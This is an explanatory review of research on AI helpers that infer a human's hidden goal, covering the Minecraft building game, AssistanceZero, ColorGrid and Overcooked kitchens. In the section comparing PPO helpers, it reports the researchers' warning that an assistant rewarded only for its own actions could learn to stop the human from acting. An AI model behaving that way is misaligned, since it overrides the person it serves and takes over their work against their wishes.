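In the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, the human wants to build a particular house, and the helper can't see the plan. The building space is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each cell holds air or one of nine kinds of block. The goal θ specifies the contents of every cell. Both players gain a point for each correct change and lose one for each mistake.

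The plans come from a dataset of houses that people built. If every arrangement of blocks were equally likely, the finished part of a house would give the helper no information about the rest. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to want structure. For repeated assistance games in general, their efficient algorithms guarantee results approaching 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of what the best pair of policies would achieve. They prove that guaranteeing a higher fraction is computationally intractable.

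Some ways of helping in the game are also easier than others. Once the human has outlined the foundation, the helper can dig it out while knowing little else about the house, but it needs specific information to add decorations. To keep training practical, the researchers wrote a simulator that runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft.

### The same algorithm with and without the goal

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which Gessler and colleagues also used in OvercookedV2. When Laidlaw and colleagues let a PPO agent see the plan and build alone, it completed 96 per cent of the house in five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for people, and all of it in 20 minutes.

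The researchers then used PPO to train a helper that couldn't see the plan. Its partner was a model that imitated human builders. The table shows averages over 1,000 games with houses not used in training.

| Helper | House completed by the pair | Building actions by the human model | Share built by the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
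| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with extra training on correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO can learn to build, so its failure as a helper is good evidence that a hidden goal is a separate difficulty. But the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The agent that saw the plan worked alone, while the helper had a partner whose actions also affected the reward. The training settings also imply that the lone builder trained for about 32 million timesteps and the PPO helper for only 5 million.

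Neither difference seems to explain most of the failure. Even when the helper was rewarded only for its own actions, which removes the partner's direct effect on the reward, PPO built no more than 3.5 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero, the researchers' own method, did far better with about 8 million timesteps of training. Laidlaw and colleagues warn against rewarding a real assistant only for its own actions, because this could encourage it to stop the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

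### Why separating prediction from action helps

An untrained helper places blocks roughly at random. Even in a cell that needs a block, a random choice among nine kinds is right only one time in nine, so the average reward is 1/9 − 8/9, or about −0.78. Because building loses points on average early in training, PPO settles on a policy that builds almost nothing. The helper then rarely gets to learn that watching the human would improve its guesses.

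If a block is right with probability p, placing it earns 2p − 1 on average, so the helper should place a block only when it is more than 50 per cent sure the block is right. PPO has to learn from the same noisy rewards both how to predict the house and how to act on its predictions.

AssistanceZero learns these separately. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. This kind of search needs to know where each move leads and what it earns. In the building game, the next state depends on the human's action and the reward depends on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero's network therefore predicts the human's next action and the probability of each kind of block in each cell. The search estimates the reward for a pair of actions as

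R̂(h, aᴴ, aᴿ) = Σ_θ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) · p̂(θ | h′),

where h′ is the history after those actions. The program doesn't have to go through 10⁴⁰⁰ houses to compute this. The reward can be added up cell by cell, so 11,000 probabilities are enough (1,100 cells with ten options each).

The training algorithm can use the true plan to correct these predictions even when the helper has built nothing. Once the helper is 60 per cent sure of a block, the search estimates that placing it is worth 0.2 points, and the policy can learn to place it.

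Better goal predictions alone don't produce a good helper. When a goal-prediction task was added to the best version of PPO, the helper's share of the house fell from 7.2 to 2.8 per cent. AssistanceZero's search matters mainly during training, since the helper built 27.3 per cent of the house without search at test time. Without memory, it built essentially nothing.

Sixteen people also tried the final helper, AssistanceZero. After building a house once for practice, each person built it four more times in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an AI trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections, such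 as when it had built several wrong blocks and broke the rest after the person broke one or two.

The simulated human used to train the final helper is less realistic in one respect, because it plans as if the helper will do nothing and so has no reason to wait or choose a clearer action as a signal. Malik and colleagues' small kitchen therefore remains the better place to study deliberate teaching. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also relies on a fixed model of the user, but for conversations where the assistant doesn't know what the user intends.

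### Failure with only three goals

Standard algorithms can fail when the goal is hidden, even if there are very few possible goals. In *ColorGrid* (Risukhin, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a leader and a follower share a 32-by-32 grid scattered with blocks in three colours. One colour earns points and the other two lose them. The leader, who stands in for the human, knows which colour is right, and the follower has to work it out from what the leader collects. The right colour changes at about 2 per cent of timesteps.

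The researchers trained followers with PPO on three sets of rewards. If the right colour earns g points and a wrong one loses 1, collecting a block has a positive expected reward only when the follower's probability of being right is above 1/(g + 1), and a blind guess is right with probability 1/3.

| Right colour | Wrong colour | Average for a blind guess | Certainty needed | What the follower learned |
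|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −1 | +0.67 | 20% | To collect every colour |
| +2 | −1 | 0 | 33% | To collect the right colour often, with some mistakes |
| +1 | −1 | −0.33 | 50% | To avoid all blocks |

The follower in the last row failed in much the same way as the PPO helper in Minecraft. The inference was easy, as shown by a hand-written follower that went for the last colour the leader had collected and beat all the trained ones.

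Agents also struggled when the goal was visible. With the rewards in the last row, agents that could both see the right colour averaged −0.7 points, compared with 48.8 when the researchers phased in the penalty gradually. Changing how often the goal switched made little difference. Much of the difficulty seems to come from the points agents lose while trying things out, though the comparison of rewards relied on a single training run for each version.

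PPO can also succeed with a hidden goal. It reached high self-play scores in OvercookedV2, where the informed player was learning too and both players received extra training rewards for steps that matched the recipe.

Small sets of goals are also enough to test when a helper should commit to a guess. In *MindZero* (2026), a helper has to work out which two coloured blocks a human wants to put together. If it waits too long, it is little help, but acting early on a wrong guess can do a lot of harm.

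Testing a helper on a few goals can't show whether it can generalise to new ones. In ColorGrid, a helper can handle every goal by copying the leader's last colour, while a helper in the building game needs to cope with unfamiliar houses. Small hidden-recipe kitchens are also becoming less demanding. Chirra and colleagues designed two more layouts, where self-play agents scored 90 and 80 in their own pairs but only 31 and 36 with unfamiliar partners. Programs written by the latest language models worked well together on these layouts, even when they came from separate runs.

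### How many soups are there?

An OvercookedV2 recipe has three ingredients, which may repeat and whose order doesn't matter. With k ingredients available, there are k soups that use only one of them, k(k − 1) that use two units of one and one of another, and k(k − 1)(k − 2)/6 that use three different ones. The total is

(k + 2)(k + 1)k / 6.

| Ingredients (k) | Possible recipes | Share that contain a given ingredient |
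|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 75% |
| 3 | 10 | 60% |
| 4 | 20 | 50% |
| 5 | 35 | 43% |
| 10 | 220 | 25% |

Matching the building game's 10⁴⁰⁰ goals would take about 4 × 10¹³³ ingredients, but OvercookedV2 allows at most ten. Eight well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one of 220 soups, while identifying one of 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely houses would take 1,329.

A hidden-recipe kitchen is therefore far too simple to meet the first requirement. OvercookedV2 also lacks the structure, because its recipes are equally likely and a helper gains nothing by learning which ingredients tend to go together. A designer could change this by making some combinations more common.

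The kitchen can meet the second requirement on a small scale. Every soup needs a plate, so the helper can fetch one without knowing the recipe. With two ingredients and all four recipes, an onion is a safe first ingredient for three of them, but the helper must know the exact recipe to complete the soup. Adding more ingredients makes early help riskier, since with k ingredients each one appears in 3/(k + 2) of the recipes. A designer could offset this by requiring an onion in every soup, which would leave 55 recipes if ten ingredients were available.

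Training is already practical. Gessler and colleagues trained their agents for 30 to 50 million timesteps in the coordination layouts, using a fast simulator that runs many games at once.

Another way to raise the number of goals is to hide a whole menu. If ten soups are served in a set order and each is chosen from 220, there are about 2.7 × 10²³ possible menus. If the choices are unrelated, however, the helper faces the same 220-way guess ten times. A hidden menu would test more than that only if earlier soups were evidence about later ones, for example because someone who has avoided onions twice will probably avoid them again.

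## What decides whether a kitchen tests assistance

Most of the kitchens described so far contain one part of an assistance game and leave out another. Carroll and colleagues worked hard to find realistic partners for their agents, but those partners had no private goal. Gessler and colleagues hid the recipe from the cook, then gave the human's role to another trained agent. Laidlaw and colleagues consider the goals in earlier assistance games too few and too simple. These disagreements come down to four questions:

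- Does the helper's score depend on the human's hidden goal or on the score the game posts?
- Does the goal vary between episodes and stay hidden from the helper?
- Are there too many goals for the helper to memorise a response to each one?
- Does the player who knows the goal behave like a person?

The scoring rule comes first because a helper that earns only the posted score has no reason to give the human anything else, as the example with two pots showed. If the goal never varies, training can build the right response into the helper, which then has nothing to infer. A kitchen with a few goals can test whether the helper infers which one applies, but not whether it could handle a new one. Designers can test that by holding some goals back from training. Laidlaw and colleagues used separate sets of houses for training and testing, and a kitchen with 220 recipes could keep 40 for the test.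 If the human model is unrealistic, the kitchen can still test goal inference, but a good result may not carry over to people.

In the table, "partly" marks an entry that is open to dispute, and the last column gives the reason.

| Environment | Scored on the hidden goal | Goal varies and stays hidden | Too many goals to memorise | Informed player acts like a person | Reason for "partly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
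| Overcooked-AI, 2019 rules | No | No | No | No such player | – |
| Three salads on a shared menu | No | Partly | No | No such player | The partner's choice varies, but every salad earns 10 points |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Goals: 34,992 combinations exist, but training used 18. Player: people took part, but the training partners had invented rewards |
| Two cooks with private recipes | Partly | Yes | No | No | The test records whether the human's recipe is satisfied, but the robot pursues its own |
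| OvercookedV2 | Yes | Partly | No | No | In four of the six layouts, a button or delivery signal can reveal the recipe |
| Onion soup with the reward withheld | Partly | No | No | Partly | Score: the soup the human wants is also the one the game rewards. Player: a clone stands in for the human |
| Meal inference with 30 recipes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Goals: the robot can work without a list, but every meal comes from the same 30. Player: only three people tried it |
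| Building game in Minecraft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | People tested the helper, but it trained with a builder that plans as if the helper will do nothing |

No kitchen clearly meets all four criteria. The 30-recipe kitchen comes closest, but it doesn't use the Overcooked-AI code. OvercookedV2 has the right scoring rule, but its informed player is a weak substitute for a person.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their simulated substitutes for human builders by measuring how well each one predicted the actions of people building alone (using cross entropy, where lower is better) and how much of a house it finished in five minutes.

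| Builder | Prediction error | House completed in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 96% |
| Maximises reward, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 17% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real people | – | 42% |

The two reward maximisers build much too fast and predict people poorly. Helpers trained with them also did worst when paired with the other simulated builders. Gessler and colleagues also trained their informed agents in OvercookedV2 to maximise reward, so a cook that works well with those agents could still misread a person.

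### Is a goal just another kind of partner?

One could still argue that goal inference is just a form of partner adaptation. On this view, a human who wants tomato soup and a human who wants onion soup are two types of partner, like one who circles the ring clockwise and one who goes the other way. This is mathematically valid: if θ counts as part of the state, the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is a fixed function of the larger state (s, θ) and the two actions. The assistance game is then an ordinary common-payoff game in which one player can see more of the state than the other.

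The objection is right about predicting behaviour. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), a language-model agent that knows both recipes makes burritos with a partner. It keeps a probability for each of six roles the partner may have taken on, such as preparing rice or serving, and uses these to choose a complementary job. The inference method would be the same if the agent tracked possible meals instead of roles. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) adds arrows and icons to the human's screen to show the agent's predicted moves. Both players earn the same reward for each soup, so the "intention" shown is where the agent will go next.

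The objection fails for what the helper should do with its prediction. *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) gives each type of teammate k its own transition probabilities P_k, because the same action can lead to different results with different teammates. The reward r is the same for every type, 100 when the cook delivers a soup and −1 otherwise. The agent therefore already knows what each result is worth, and it learns the type to predict how the kitchen will change. A human's goal θ can change the reward as well as the transitions, so the helper has to learn both P_θ and r_θ.

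*Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (2022) varies only the teammate in its Overcooked test, not the task. The possible teammates include one who never waits for the agent, one who acts only in response to it, and one who stays in the same place.

### What a player needs to know

In *Who Needs to Know?*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023) worked out how much a player must know about a partner to play as well as possible. They treat two partners as strategically equivalent if exactly the same policies are best responses to both. A player needs to know only which group of equivalent partners it is facing.

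In one small game, a player chooses A or B while the partner chooses C, D or E. A earns a point if the partner plays C or E, and B earns a point if the partner plays D. The player has to know whether D is more likely than C and E combined, but can ignore the difference between C and E.

In one of the short cooking tasks that apply the same idea, two cooks have seven timesteps to put a tomato in a pot and then an onion exactly one timestep later. Partners fall into two groups, depending on who fetches which ingredient. When the pot blocks the cooks' view of each other, there are six groups, because the cooks must also agree on one of three times for the tomato.

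In a version of Coordination Ring, the cooks have 11 timesteps to get an onion and a tomato into the same pot. All partners fall into a single group, so a cook doesn't need to know in advance which way its partner will walk or which pot they will use. It can watch and respond. This agrees with Gessler and colleagues' argument about full visibility. However, the calculation covers only partners who would play optimally from any state, even after a mistake. The agents that kept colliding with people in the 2019 study did not play like that, and many people don't either.

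These results assume one reward that both players know. In an assistance game, the best response also depends on the goal:

BR(πᴴ, θ) = argmax over πᴿ of J(πᴴ, πᴿ; θ).

Two people with identical behaviour can need different help. Lauffer and colleagues use driving to illustrate that a player can ignore some information, since a driver needs to know which side of the road other cars will use but not where they are going. A taxi driver, however, has to know the passenger's destination, because it determines whether the journey is a success.

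Even a perfect forecast of the human's behaviour would not always reveal their goal because, as Yu and colleagues note, the same policy can be optimal under several rewards.

The definition of equivalence also identifies hidden goals that don't matter. If a helper can only carry plates, its best response may be the same for every soup, in which case hiding the recipe doesn't test whether it can infer the goal.

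### Two measurements

Two numbers could show how much a hidden goal matters in a particular kitchen. They are a new proposal, and none of the papers discussed above defines them. Both require a score that counts the human's goal and a stated model of how the human behaves. Let V_told be the score of the best helper that is told the goal, V_watch the score of the best helper that isn't told but can watch the human, and V_blind the score of the best helper that isn't told and ignores the human's actions. Then

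cost of not knowing the goal = V_told − V_watch,

value of watching = V_watch − V_blind.

Neither can be negative if each helper is the best of its kind, since a helper can always ignore extra information. In standard Overcooked-AI, the loss from not knowing the goal is zero, because telling the agent that the goal is onion soup adds nothing.

The value of watching can be positive even there, since an agent that ignores its partner will get in the way. In Ying and colleagues' cooking test, pairs did better when the assistant chose its messages well than when they stayed silent, even though both players knew the meal. A stricter comparison would let the "blind" helper use the human's actions to coordinate but keep its belief about the goal fixed. The value of watching would then be zero in standard Overcooked-AI too.

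Some published results allow rough estimates.

| Environment | Cost of not knowing the goal | Value of watching |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Overcooked-AI | 0 | No estimate |
| Building game in Minecraft | At most 20 percentage points of the house | About 9 percentage points |
| Meal inference, no recipe list | At most 3.1 steps per meal | No estimate |
| OvercookedV2, Test-Time Simple | No estimate | About 120 points |

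In the building game, AssistanceZero and the simulated human completed 79.8 per cent of the house, so not knowing the goal lowers completion by at most about 20 percentage points. The simulated human completed 70.8 per cent alone. If a helper that ignores the human can't improve on that, watching the human adds about 9 points, though a better helper than AssistanceZero would raise that figure.

For meal inference, the estimate is the number of unnecessary steps that Ghose and colleagues counted for their best version without a recipe list. Both partners can do every step equally fast, so each mistake wastes one step, and a helper that knew the meal would make no mistakes. The count excludes the time the human spent answering questions.

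In OvercookedV2, a cook that ignores its partner and alternates between the two soups can earn about 49 points from eight deliveries. The best programs in Chirra and colleagues' study averaged 172 in Test-Time Simple, about 120 points more. A designer could easily measure how many points the cook loses by not knowing the recipe, because each layout is a few lines of text and adding a recipe indicator to the cook's room would take one extra character.

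The wrong comparison can distort both numbers. The random helper in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* is a poor substitute for the best helper that doesn't know the goal, because it may block the human's path. Training problems can also make a helper that is told the goal look useless, as happened in ColorGrid with agents that could see the right colour.

### People who act to be understood

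The estimates also depend on how the human behaves, and a fixed human model may leave out actions people choose partly to show the robot what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a human who chooses actions this way. In its example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and each have one more to place, with the human going first. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns the pair 1 point, and each wrong one loses them 1.

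Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability b of 20 per cent and assumes that the human acts as if alone. Such a human always places a block at the side for the wide shape, but is equally likely to choose either position for the tall one. After seeing a block at the side, the robot's probability for the wide shape is

2b / (1 + b) = 0.4 / 1.2 = 1/3.

The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its own block on top. If the human starts on top instead, the robot places its block at the side. The pair builds the tall shape either way, and a human who wants the wide one can't prevent it. Assuming the human is more rational doesn't help, because 1/3 is already the limit for a perfectly rational human acting alone.

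Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call their solution pragmatic-pedagogic best response. The robot first models a human who works alone, then a simple robot that learns from that human. Next, it models a human who foresees the simple robot's reactions and chooses the action with the best result. Finally, it interprets the real human's action as if this more strategic human had chosen it. A block at the side now indicates the wide shape, and a block on top indicates the tall one.

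The paper's rewards give the following average scores when the wide shape has a 20 per cent chance.

| Helper | Human acts as if alone | Human acts to be understood |
|---|---|---|
| Told the shape | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Assumes the human acts as if alone | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Interprets the human's block as a signal | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Ignores the human and always places its block at the side | 1.2 | 2.0 |

When the human acts as if alone, the helper loses 0.4 points by not knowing the goal and gains 0.4 by watching the human. Both differences fall to zero when the human acts to be understood, even though the goal is still hidden. The last two rows match because the helper that interprets signals also places its block at the side every time. The human chooses the position that makes this placement work, so the helper doesn't need to infer the goal.

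The sandwich and soup example has the same weakness. A helper could always prepare meat and then bread. A human who knew this plan could add one bread for a sandwich or two tomatoes for soup, and either meal would be ready in two steps. A kitchen tests the helper better if the human can't make up for what the helper doesn't know. Several OvercookedV2 layouts do this by keeping the informed player away from the pot.

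Interpreting actions as signals also carries a risk. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that doing so makes the robot more responsive to people even if its model of them is inaccurate. In their example, it lets a person get the wide shape. But if people act as if they were alone, the average score falls from 1.6 to 1.2, because some who want the tall shape start at the side and get the wide one.

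The researchers prove that their method finds an optimal pair of policies when each goal has its own best actions for the human and signalling does not lower the score. The pair then scores as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Because no two goals can share an action, the six actions in Overcooked-AI could distinguish at most six goals in one step. A kitchen with 220 recipes would need a series of signals, which the researchers leave to future work.

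Their experiments use simulated humans, so they don't show whether people signal in this way. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 games, half of them with a human assistant who couldn't see the plan. A model trained only on the solo games predicted people's actions in the assisted games slightly worse than one trained on assisted games (an error of 2.15 against 2.06). People may therefore act a little differently when they have help, but with so few games the difference could be chance. It could also arise because an assistant changes what is left to build.
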